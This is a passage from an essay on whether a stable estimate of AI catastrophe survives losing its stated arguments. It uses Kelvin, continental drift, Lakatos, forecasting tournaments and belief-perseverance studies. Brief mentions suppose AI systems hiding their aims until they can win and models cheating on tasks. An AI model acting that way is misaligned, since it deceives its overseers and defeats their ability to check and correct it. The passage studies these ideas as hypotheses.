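where T is the initial temperature above that of the surface, κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth near the surface. With an initial temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of about 36°C per kilometre, Kelvin got 98 million years.

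His second argument was that if the Sun's heat came from shrinking under its own gravity, the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million. The third was about the Earth's shape. Tides gradually slow the Earth's rotation, so if the Earth had solidified many billions of years ago, it would have been spinning much faster and would have set with a larger bulge at the equator than it has. Kelvin concluded that it solidified less than about a billion years ago.

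The arguments about cooling and shape both assumed that the Earth's interior was too rigid to flow, but hot rock deep in the Earth does flow, very slowly. The arguments about cooling and the Sun both assumed that physicists knew of every large source of heat, but they did not yet know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth, or nuclear fusion, which heats the Sun.

Kelvin's serious mistake in calculating the Earth's age was to assume a rigid interior. England and colleagues reject the usual explanation, that radioactivity ruined his calculation. According to a paper quoted in *My Scientific American article on Kelvin and Darwin* (2021), a rigid Earth loses heat by conduction through a shallow layer, with or without radioactivity. In 100 million years, conduction draws heat from little more than the outermost hundred kilometres, and radioactivity in so thin a layer would barely have changed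 Kelvin's answer. If rock flows, however, it carries heat up from far below and keeps the ground warm for much longer. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, saw this in the 1890s. He imagined a thin solid shell over a well-stirred interior and, according to Lienhard, got an age of two or three billion years, but Kelvin dismissed his argument.

So Kelvin had fewer independent arguments than he seemed to. An onlooker in 1870 couldn't have known that the Earth's interior flows, but he could have written out each argument's premises and noticed that two of the arguments assumed it doesn't. Ruth's three arguments deserve the same check. All three seem to assume, for instance, that AI will strengthen whoever or whatever causes the catastrophe faster than it strengthens the people trying to prevent it. If that is wrong, replacing the argument about the leap with one about competition or a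 pandemic won't support her estimate.

### Why continental drift survived the loss of its mechanism

Continental drift required the Earth's interior to flow. England and colleagues suggest that scientists might have accepted the theory decades earlier if they had taken more notice of Perry.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. He proposed that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had moved them. The physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Some geologists still believed in drift, and in the late 1920s Arthur Holmes, an expert on radioactive heat, suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents. *The continental drift controversy* (Frankel, 2012) dates the dispute over the mechanism to 1921–1951. By the end of the 1960s, most earth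 scientists had accepted that the continents move, with flowing rock as part of the explanation.

Like Ruth, drift's supporters lost an argument, kept their conclusion and adopted another argument for it. But they still had Wegener's main evidence, which was that coastlines, fossils and rock formations matched across oceans, and none of it depended on what moved the continents. Losing the mechanism should have made them somewhat less confident, since a theory with no known cause is less likely to be true. Historians disagree about how much the missing mechanism mattered even to opponents. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, quotes the common view that drift stayed controversial because scientists lacked good tests and a convincing mechanism. Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, argues that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with their standards for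 how to do geology.

Ruth has nothing like the fossils. A catastrophe that hasn't happened leaves no traces, so most arguments for expecting one describe how it would come about. When such an argument fails, there is usually much less left over than Wegener's supporters had. (We also remember drift because it turned out to be right. It can't tell us how often people who kept a theory after losing its mechanism turned out to be wrong.)

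Opponents of continental drift also changed their arguments while continuing to reject it, like the sceptic who keeps his estimate of AI catastrophe at 1% while his reasons change. Jeffreys first argued that Wegener's forces were too weak, and later that the rock beneath the crust could not flow in the convection currents Holmes's mechanism required. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* describes critics who in 1974 were still citing his later argument as "fatal" to such currents.

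### Lakatos's criterion

The philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) offers a way to separate good replacements from bad ones. Lakatos noticed that scientists rarely abandon a central claim as soon as something contradicts it. They change the assumptions around it instead, which he thought could be reasonable. A change counts in a theory's favour if it leads to a new prediction, especially one that comes true. If the change only reconciles the theory with what people already know, Lakatos called the theory "degenerating".

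Astronomers made the same kind of change twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its orbit too. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

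The new account of drift passed Lakatos's test. If the sea floor forms at ridges and spreads outwards, the cooling rock should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field in matching stripes on either side of the ridge. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* lists these stripes among the main evidence for plate tectonics. Wegener did not need the stripes to explain his fossils, so they were additional evidence.

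The test is harder to apply to Ruth, because the event she predicts would come too late to settle anything. But her new arguments should still have implications for the years before it. If competition is the danger, we should see companies and governments giving AI systems decisions that their own staff think the systems aren't ready for. If misuse is the danger, we should see small groups trying to cause harm with AI and getting further than they could have without it. The sceptic who now relies on obedience should expect AI systems to keep following instructions as people give them more freedom. Some arguments have no such implications. If AI systems will hide their aims until they can win, for example, they might behave exactly as well until then as safe ones would. That doesn't refute the argument, but adopting it just after a more testable one has failed is suspicious, because it makes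 the position harder to check.

Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably stay with a theory after it started degenerating, provided they were honest about its poor record. A supporter of continental drift in 1935 could have said that he still believed in it but that nobody had a good account of how it worked. Ruth could say something similar, though she would find it hard to defend her 30% estimate at the same time.

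### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis's essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) describes a closely related pattern. In its example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis argues that when there are many options, the best one by one standard is rarely the best by another, just as the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players. Lewis grants that good things often go together, so whatever is best for the arts may still do fairly well for welfare.

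Lewis takes it as a warning sign when someone changes her mind about an important question but not about closely related ones. He says people defend such unchanged views by showing that their old favourite does some good by the new standard, without comparing it with the alternatives. Ruth has to show that competition would lead to catastrophe often enough to justify 30%, not just that it could, and that someone starting from the competition argument would have arrived at a similar figure.

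Lewis warns that accusations of bias are easy to return. Oliver might claim that people who know opera well have learned something that outsiders haven't. Lewis suggests checking the order in which people met the ideas. If those who came to opera first usually think it best for welfare, and those who thought about welfare first usually don't, somebody is biased. A similar check is possible for AI. Suppose people who once believed in the leap now put the chance of catastrophe at 30% because of competition, while people who never believed in it hear the same argument and say 5%. The former believers might know more, but they might also be carrying over a number from an argument they have given up.

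### Checking a replacement argument

The first thing to check is whether the new argument was on record before the old one failed. If Ruth wrote in 2014 that competition also worried her, she didn't invent the worry to rescue her estimate. The weight she gave it then also matters, because someone who listed forty dangers in 2014 will nearly always have one to fall back on. If Ruth called competition a minor concern then, she needs to explain why it now supports almost the whole 30%.

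Next, work out what the new argument implies. Different routes to catastrophe would normally have different probabilities, come at different times and call for different remedies:

| Argument | When the risk is greatest | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap (Ruth, 2014) | Within days of one system pulling ahead | Getting its goals right beforehand |
| Competition (Ruth, 2020) | Over years, as people hand over decisions | Agreements that slow the race and keep people in charge |
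| Engineered pandemic (Ruth, 2026) | Once AI can guide a small group through the work, perhaps before AGI | Restricting dangerous capabilities and screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| AI is centuries away (sceptic, 2014) | Not this century | Very little for now |
| AI is obedient (sceptic, 2026) | Whenever dangerous people can give it orders | Controlling who can use it |

If Ruth changes her argument from the leap to a pandemic and still recommends exactly the research she recommended in 2014, on the same schedule, her advice probably doesn't depend on the new argument. The sceptic should have changed his advice too. An obedient AI system will obey criminals unless someone prevents it, so he now has a reason to support some controls that would have seemed pointless when he thought AI was centuries away. Either of them could have a good explanation for one thing staying the same, but the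 probability, the timing and the remedies are much less likely to all stay the same by chance when the argument changes.

The last check is to ask what would make the person give up the new argument, and how far her estimate would then fall. In the dispute over drift, the age of the sea floor provided a clear test. If the sea floor forms at ridges and later sinks back into the Earth, it should be much younger than the continents. The critics of 1974 maintained that it was Archaean, or more than two and a half billion years old, which would have made the theory wrong. Deep-ocean drilling found nothing older than about 200 million years. Ruth could make a similar commitment. For example, she could say that she will drop the pandemic argument and cut her estimate to 15% if AI systems still give untrained people no real help with dangerous biology by 2030.

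## Checking a claim to unstated evidence

Ruth could refuse to make any such commitment. She might say that she brought up the leap, competition and the pandemic only to try to explain a judgement she had formed in other ways, and that they were never her reasons for the 30%.

She could have good reasons for her figure that she didn't state. Suppose she had sat through dozens of meetings in which a technology company promised to test a product thoroughly, then released it early because a rival had moved first. Each meeting was weak evidence, and she has forgotten most of them, but together they gave her a sense of how people behave when safety costs money. She also trusts several colleagues with more technical knowledge, and she has read unpublished drafts. When a journalist asked her in 2014 to justify her figure, she couldn't convey all of that, so she gave him the argument about a sudden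 leap. On this account, the argument's failure shows only that she explained herself badly. She still has the evidence from the meetings, colleagues and drafts, so she need not change her 30% estimate.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic defence of this kind of knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise one face among a thousand, for instance, without being able to say how. A witness may describe a thief's nose wrongly and still pick him out of a line-up.

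But this reply makes it harder to explain why Ruth's credence hasn't changed in twelve years. If her judgement comes from many small observations, she has presumably gone on making them since 2014, and they should have moved her estimate. Seven observations in the same direction, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, would take her from 30% to more than 45%. Her later observations may have cancelled out, but then she should at least be able to say that some were reassuring.

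### Private arguments and borrowed confidence

Some of Ruth's unstated evidence may already have been put into words, but only in private. In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel said that AI safety researchers had very different pictures of the risk, and that many of these were "in people's heads or in private Google docs". He had learned much of the case for a sudden jump by talking to people. He had also heard people object that he was unfairly discounting arguments because nobody had written them up properly.

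Garfinkel preferred to see an argument in detail before giving it much weight. People often think an argument is sound until they write it down and find a gap, or until a stranger reads it and raises an objection they hadn't considered.

He also described how people can come to rely on private arguments that may not exist. Someone notices a gap in the case for AI risk, assumes a better-informed person has filled it in a document she hasn't seen, and keeps quiet. Others see that the case is widely accepted and conclude somebody must have vetted it. Lempel compared this to an information cascade, in which people take each other's apparent confidence as evidence. If Ruth is relying on unpublished drafts, she can show them to a critic, or at least say whether she has read them in full.

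Trust in other people's judgement is harder to dismiss, since it is the best reason most of us have for believing that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. But a credence based on colleagues' views should change when those views change. If the people Ruth trusted in 2014 have since cut their estimates tenfold, as Garfinkel did, hers should have fallen too.

She also has to know what they think, which is harder than it sounds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the 2022 forecasting tournament, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. Someone who makes this mistake and then defers to the average view will sincerely arrive at too high a figure. A sceptic who assumes all sensible people share his doubts could make the opposite mistake.

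### Kempe's proof and Severi's surfaces

The four colour theorem illustrates Garfinkel's point that there may be a sound intuition behind a flawed proof. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He imagined the smallest map that needed a fifth colour, and knew that some country on it must have five neighbours or fewer. He removed that country, coloured the rest with four colours, and tried to free a colour for the missing country by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which the two swaps interfere. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by extending Kempe's method and using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of countries.

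A mathematician who still believed the four-colour theorem after 1890 had good reasons that didn't depend on the failed step in Kempe's proof. Nobody had ever drawn a map that needed five colours, and Heawood had used the sound part of Kempe's work to prove that no map needs six.

The Italian school of algebraic geometry, whose leaders included Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi, had equally strong intuitions about the surfaces that polynomial equations describe. Some of them trusted these intuitions where their proofs had gaps. They were often right, and later mathematicians confirmed Enriques's classification of surfaces by stricter methods. But in 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface pinches like two cones meeting at their tips, and in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. Severi had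 also claimed that a certain space associated with a surface always has finitely many dimensions, but David Mumford showed in 1968 that it can have infinitely many.

Severi was one of the most experienced geometers alive, but a colleague in 1946 couldn't have told from his confidence which of his intuitions would prove correct. Believers in the four colour theorem had evidence as well as confidence, because every map anyone coloured was a small test that the theorem could have failed. If Ruth wants to compare herself to them, she needs similar evidence, meaning facts that favour 30% and don't depend on the arguments she has lost. The core that her old and new arguments share is too vague to provide it.

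Garfinkel drew another comparison in which the sound intuition belongs to the critic. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible. People could tell that he was wrong, but by Garfinkel's account nobody explained the mistake really clearly until about 1900, because the explanation needs ideas such as infinite sums. Arguments about AI also use slippery concepts, such as intelligence and goals. Garfinkel therefore thought that a common-sense feeling that something is off deserves some weight, even if the person who has it can't defend it. A sceptic at 1% can appeal to tacit evidence just as Ruth can. (Zeno's critics did have the advantage of being able to walk across a room.)

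How much Ruth's failed attempts should count against her depends on how hard her evidence is to express. Suppose we are 70% sure that her judgement reflects real evidence. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 39%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 9%, which makes 30% overall. Suppose too that if she has real evidence, each attempt to express it has a 40% chance of producing a sound argument, and that if she has none, she never produces one. Two failures should then lower the 70% to 46%, and the estimate to about 23%. If the chance of success per attempt is only 5%, the same two failures leave the estimate at about 29%. She can therefore keep her estimate almost unchanged only by claiming that her evidence is extremely hard to put into words, which makes it hard for anyone else to rely on.

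### Where people can learn good intuitions

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent decades documenting the errors that intuition produces, and his colleague in the field Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular, so that the cues an expert can notice are reliably linked to particular outcomes. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn which cues matter. Confidence can't replace these conditions, because people can feel confident without having any skill.

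One of Kahneman and Klein's examples is nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many babies and soon found out which ones were ill. People who forecast distant political events have few cases to learn from and wait a long time for the outcomes, so Kahneman and Klein did not expect them to develop the same kind of skill.

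They also observed that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. This matters for p(doom), which combines several kinds of judgement:

| Judgement | How regular is the environment? | When do people find out they were wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| How a current AI model will behave on a familiar kind of task | Fairly regular, though a new model can differ from the last | Within minutes or days |
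| How well AI systems will score on a known benchmark next year | Trends help, but they sometimes break | In about a year |
| How companies and governments will react to an AI accident | Loosely regular | After months or years, with few cases to learn from |
| Whether AI far more capable than people would cause a catastrophe | Nobody knows | Not before such AI exists |

Someone who tests AI models every day can learn to sense when one is about to cheat on a task, and we should take that seriously even if she can't explain it. Intuitive forecasts of AI progress a year or more ahead have been less reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

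More recent forecasters have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to something like human extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. They did worse on some of AI's effects outside the laboratory. For example, they expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

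The judgement in the last row of the table meets neither condition. Nobody has practised predicting AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Ruth may well have learned from her meetings to tell when a company is going to break a promise. Her 30% depends partly on that skill, but it also depends on several judgements about how a broken promise would lead to human extinction, which she couldn't have learned to make in meetings. A sceptic who has spent thirty years watching overhyped technologies disappoint is in much the same position.

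### Short-term accuracy and long-run risk

If people who forecast the next few years well also judged distant dangers well, we could use their forecasting records to decide whose unstated evidence to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this with data from its 2022 tournament, in which experts gave a much higher risk of extinction from AI than superforecasters did. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The institute scored participants on those questions and compared their scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

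Accuracy may still matter to long-run judgement. The participants were skilled, and a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A link between skill and worry is easy to miss when everyone being compared is fairly good at forecasting. The questions also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, not just AI. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue.

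The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute looked at four results, including an AI system's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. This is weak evidence that the experts' greater worry was also better founded, because there were only four results and both groups underestimated the progress.

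Fast progress is also mainly evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, which may not be the two sides' main disagreement. In its 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both camps for the chance that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. They differed much more on when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. Rapid progress on benchmarks might count somewhat against the later date, but it is little evidence of whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals.

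More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The institute leaves open how far a camp that is right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that extending track records to long-range questions is an open problem.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that the two sides may have failed to persuade each other because participants searched for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. Consistent with this explanation, strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. But people who sincerely expected the danger to come late would have made the same forecasts.

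### Making the claim testable

In 2014, Ruth could have told the journalist that the leap was only an illustration and that she would still say 30% without it. Her case would have sounded weaker, but she would have had much better grounds for keeping her figure later. She can still do this with the pandemic argument, at a small risk to her credibility, by calling it an illustration now, while she still believes it. If she presents it as her reason and calls it an illustration only after it fails, it will be the third argument she has treated this way.

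She can also say what would change her estimate without explaining why it would. A witness who can't describe a face still reacts differently to different faces. In the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people can do something similar even for extinction. At least half the participants in each camp had a question whose answer would be at least 5–10% as informative to them as learning for certain whether AI causes an existential catastrophe.

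The institute gives examples of questions that informative. A concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might give some event a 20% chance, and expect their estimate to fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. A sceptic at 1% might give a different event the same 20% chance, and expect their estimate to rise to 3.37% if it happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. Neither has to produce an argument. Ruth should be able to name at least one event like this, and to change her estimate when she finds out whether it has happened.

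Dated predictions would help to show whether she has the evidence. If her meetings taught her something, she should be better than people who weren't there at predicting which companies will keep their safety promises over the next year. She could write down a probability for each promise and compare her score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming each company will do what it did last time. A good score would show that she knows something about companies, but it would support her 30% only slightly, given the tournament's near-zero correlations. A bad score would count more strongly against her claim, because it would suggest that the meetings hadn't taught her much even about companies.

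Agreement is useful if the people who agree have had separate experience. A former regulator, a virologist and a machine learning engineer will mostly have seen different things. If each of them writes down a figure before hearing Ruth's, and all the figures are near 30%, they may have noticed something that none of them can quite express.

Ruth could also name in advance the people whose change of mind would change hers. In the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative question for both camps was whether their own peers would change their views on AI risk. The institute thinks the more likely explanation is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though some may defer to their peers.

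Suppose Ruth declines all of this. She says that her sense of the danger is too deep for predictions, that nothing short of the catastrophe itself could change it, and that anyone who disagrees lacks her experience. She may be sincere, but she could say this just as easily with no evidence as with a great deal, so it should not change our opinion of her 30% estimate. The sceptic at 1% and someone at 90% could say the same about their own experience, so an onlooker would have no reason to prefer her figure to theirs.

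## Inferring the real basis from an unmoved credence

If Ruth won't make predictions or name anything that would change her mind, we can judge only by her record. She has given up two arguments and still says 30%. According to line 3 of the test, this means the 2014 argument was not the basis of her estimate. Whether that follows depends on what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason, and on what people do when they give up one of their reasons.

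### Reasons that make no difference when they go

The lawyer who trusts the cards comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who used him to attack the idea that a belief can rest on a reason only if the reason causes it. Lehrer thought the complicated line of reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge that his client was innocent of the eighth murder. If knowledge has to rest on a good reason, and the cards aren't one, the lawyer's belief must rest on the reasoning. Yet the reasoning doesn't cause the belief, because without the cards, his wish to see one killer caught for all eight murders would keep the reasoning from convincing him.

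Suppose a colleague then finds a mistake in the reasoning. The lawyer still has the cards, so he goes on believing, and anyone applying the test would conclude that the reasoning was never his basis. Lehrer would have to reject that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman denied that a lawyer who believes solely because of the cards has knowledge or even a justified belief, so he could accept it. Goldman's view seems more natural, and the test works only if something like it is true.

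Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping the link between reasons and causes. On his counterfactual account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, or would have caused it had the actual causes been missing. To apply this to the lawyer, we imagine that he has the reasoning and the belief but has never seen the cards. He then can't also have the overwhelming wish to see his client convicted, because the wish would have stopped him from believing. Without the wish, the reasoning would cause the belief, so Swain counts the reasoning as a basis.

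Joseph Tolliver objected that this counts too many things as bases. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the reverse. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, she could have worked out the length from the period, so on Swain's account each belief seems to rest on the other. The same problem would arise with Ruth, because she could have argued for her 30% in many ways. If every argument that would have persuaded her counts as a basis, she can always find one that nobody has refuted.

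Kevin McCain's causal account is more useful for the test. Roughly, a reason causes a belief if changing the reason would change the belief, once we set aside any other causes that would have produced it anyway. On this account, if a table has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, the centre leg is holding it up, because the table would fall if we removed the other four legs and then that one. To test in the same way whether the leap was supporting Ruth's 30%, we would have to remove everything else that could support the estimate, and then remove the leap. In practice, we only see her lose one argument while the rest of her beliefs stay in place.

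Her loss of a second argument helps a little in identifying the real basis for her estimate. If the leap and competition had each been enough for 30%, the estimate could have stayed there until 2020 but should have fallen by 2026. It didn't, so she must have had a third support or found one in time. Each further loss that left the estimate unchanged would require another. Because the estimate is a probability, the supports must also be redundant, like the opinions of two experts who had read the same book. Otherwise, losing one would lower the estimate.

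Some accounts don't define a belief's basis by what happens to the belief when the person gives up a reason. Bondy mentions a doxastic account, on which it matters whether the reason seems good to the person, and another that appeals to what she would say if asked to defend the belief. On either account, the leap was probably Ruth's basis in 2014, because she thought it was a good reason and gave it when the journalist asked. A critic can avoid this dispute by claiming only that, when Ruth gave up the leap, her estimate didn't depend on it.

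### Reasons that start a belief and reasons that sustain it

The date matters because a reason can produce a belief and then stop sustaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining reason to the rope that holds up a hanging plant. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia can't remember how they learned it, and whatever first taught them no longer sustains the belief in this way. Some philosophers say the belief still rests on that forgotten source, while others say it now rests on something else, such as our experience that what we feel sure of usually turns out to be true.

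The encyclopedia also describes a change of reasons much like Ruth's. Someone thinks Pablo Neruda must have been a great poet because Neruda was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. He later notices that this doesn't follow, since plenty of revolutionaries can't write poetry. But he has also come to believe that everyone who wins the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and Neruda won it, so he never stops believing that Neruda was great.

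We wouldn't accuse this reader of starting from his conclusion. He really did believe it for the first reason, and the Nobel Prize was enough to take over. (He has it easier than Ruth, because he only has to go on believing. She has to find a new reason that supports the same number.)

So the leap may have produced Ruth's 30% in 2014, and something else may have begun to sustain it before 2020. Her colleagues may have come to share the figure, or she may have got used to it. Her unmoved estimate is evidence of what was sustaining it when the argument failed, but conclusion-first reasoning concerns how she reached it. Someone who reached 30% by careful argument and then kept it out of habit would produce the same record, though the habit would still be a fault.

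### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists can give people a reason, check that it changed what they believe, and then take it away, but nobody can do this with Ruth.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that they had decided the results in advance and at random. Participants understood this, but those who had supposedly done well still rated their ability higher than those who had supposedly failed. People who had watched them do the task and overheard the explanation made the same mistake.

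Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended the finding from impressions of people to general theories. In their first experiment, most of the seventy Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and their answers to questions about taking risks. In one version the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and in the other he preferred cautious ones. Participants wrote an explanation of the pattern they had found. Most of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the pattern, had given other people the opposite one, and did not know the true relationship.

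All the participants then estimated how much more often successful firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions than unsuccessful ones would. Among people who hadn't learned of the deception, the two groups' average estimates were 53 percentage points apart. Among those who had, the averages were still 37 points apart, although neither group had any evidence left.

In a second experiment, only some of the 60 usable participants wrote an explanation. The gap was 81 points with no debriefing. Debriefing reduced it to 36 points for participants who had not written an explanation, but only to 68 points for those who had. Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation, once someone has made it up, keeps making the conclusion seem likely even without the evidence that prompted it. Participants wrote about brave firefighters who save lives while timid ones stand by, or about careful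 firefighters who weigh the risks before they act. Both stories remain plausible after the two case studies turn out to be fictitious. One participant worried on the experimenters' behalf that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

These experiments are a problem for the test's first premise, that an estimate would have moved if it had lost its basis. The experimenters assigned the case studies at random, so the case studies must have produced the difference between the groups, yet much of that difference remained after the case studies were withdrawn. It would be right to infer that something else was now sustaining the students' beliefs. But it would be wrong to infer that they had settled on a conclusion before they saw the evidence, because they arrived with no opinion about firefighters worth defending.

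A person with a public p(doom) may have explained it in dozens of interviews, whereas the students wrote one page. If explaining has the same effect on her, we should expect her estimate to change too little when her argument fails, even if she first got it from that argument. The same goes for a sceptic who has spent ten years explaining why AI is safe.

Perseverance doesn't fully explain Ruth's estimate, which hasn't moved at all. Debriefing reduced the gap in both experiments, by between a sixth and just over a half, although the reduction in the first wasn't statistically significant. Some perseverance may also be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that even fictitious evidence can lead someone to notice a real mechanism, or to remember genuine evidence she had neglected. But they add that their two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, so they can't both have been right.

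In the earlier study, Ross and colleagues also told participants about perseverance itself and how it works, which was generally enough to remove their mistaken beliefs about themselves. Someone who knows about the effect therefore has less excuse for showing it, and we might reasonably ask Ruth whether she has tried to correct for it.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

The perseverance experiments concern reasons that really did influence people. Research on choice blindness concerns reasons that can't have.

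Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted everything they said afterwards. They were no better at noticing swaps when the two women looked quite different than when they looked alike.

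People's explanations for the wrong photograph were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for the right one. Some people mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Others, sounding just as sincere, gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn.

Later experiments found very different detection rates. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 swaps. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 18.9% at the time but 60.9% at some point. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* detected about 10% at the time, and more than half when researchers asked later. Either the later questions prompted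 some people to claim they had noticed, or many people notice a swap and say nothing.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people notice the swaps but say nothing. In two experiments with 64 participants in total, a computer swapped the pictures while the researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants reported them, and some participants later admitted that they had noticed and kept quiet. The researchers call this conclusive evidence, which may be too strong, since only eleven people in the first experiment provided pupil data on swaps they hadn't reported, and pupils can presumably widen before a person is aware of anything odd.

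Petter Johansson had already rejected this kind of explanation for the original study. He told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had shown the effect was real, and that participants were not simply afraid to speak up. But the social setting matters. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

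Who is right in this dispute matters little for the question about Ruth. If Johansson is right, people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, and if Grassi is right, they will knowingly give such reasons to avoid an awkward moment. Either way, a fluent reason may not be the real basis, and the same may be true of Ruth's first answer when a journalist asks her to justify a number she has never had to justify before.

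An argument that she publishes, defends against critics and revises over several years is different from the reasons given in these experiments, where people had a few seconds to choose between strangers' faces and nothing depended on the choice. We also can't learn from the experiments what would happen to an estimate if its stated argument failed, because nobody refuted the participants' reasons.

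### Judgements without reasons

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy tried to rebut people's reasons for a moral judgement. They told participants a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have protected sex. Nobody in the story is harmed, and the experimenter answered the participants' objections. At first 20% of them said that what the siblings did was OK. After the discussion this rose to only 32%, and many of the others still condemned the siblings but admitted they couldn't say why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from feelings and that the reasons come later.

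Moral dumbfounding looks like an even clearer case than Ruth's record of a conclusion that remains after the arguments for it have gone. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) questioned whether participants' reasons had really gone. They were told that what the siblings did was harmless, but they didn't have to believe it. Someone who suspected that the siblings would regret it still had an ordinary reason to disapprove. Royzman and colleagues therefore looked for participants who had no such reason left. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, they found fourteen, of whom only three disapproved.

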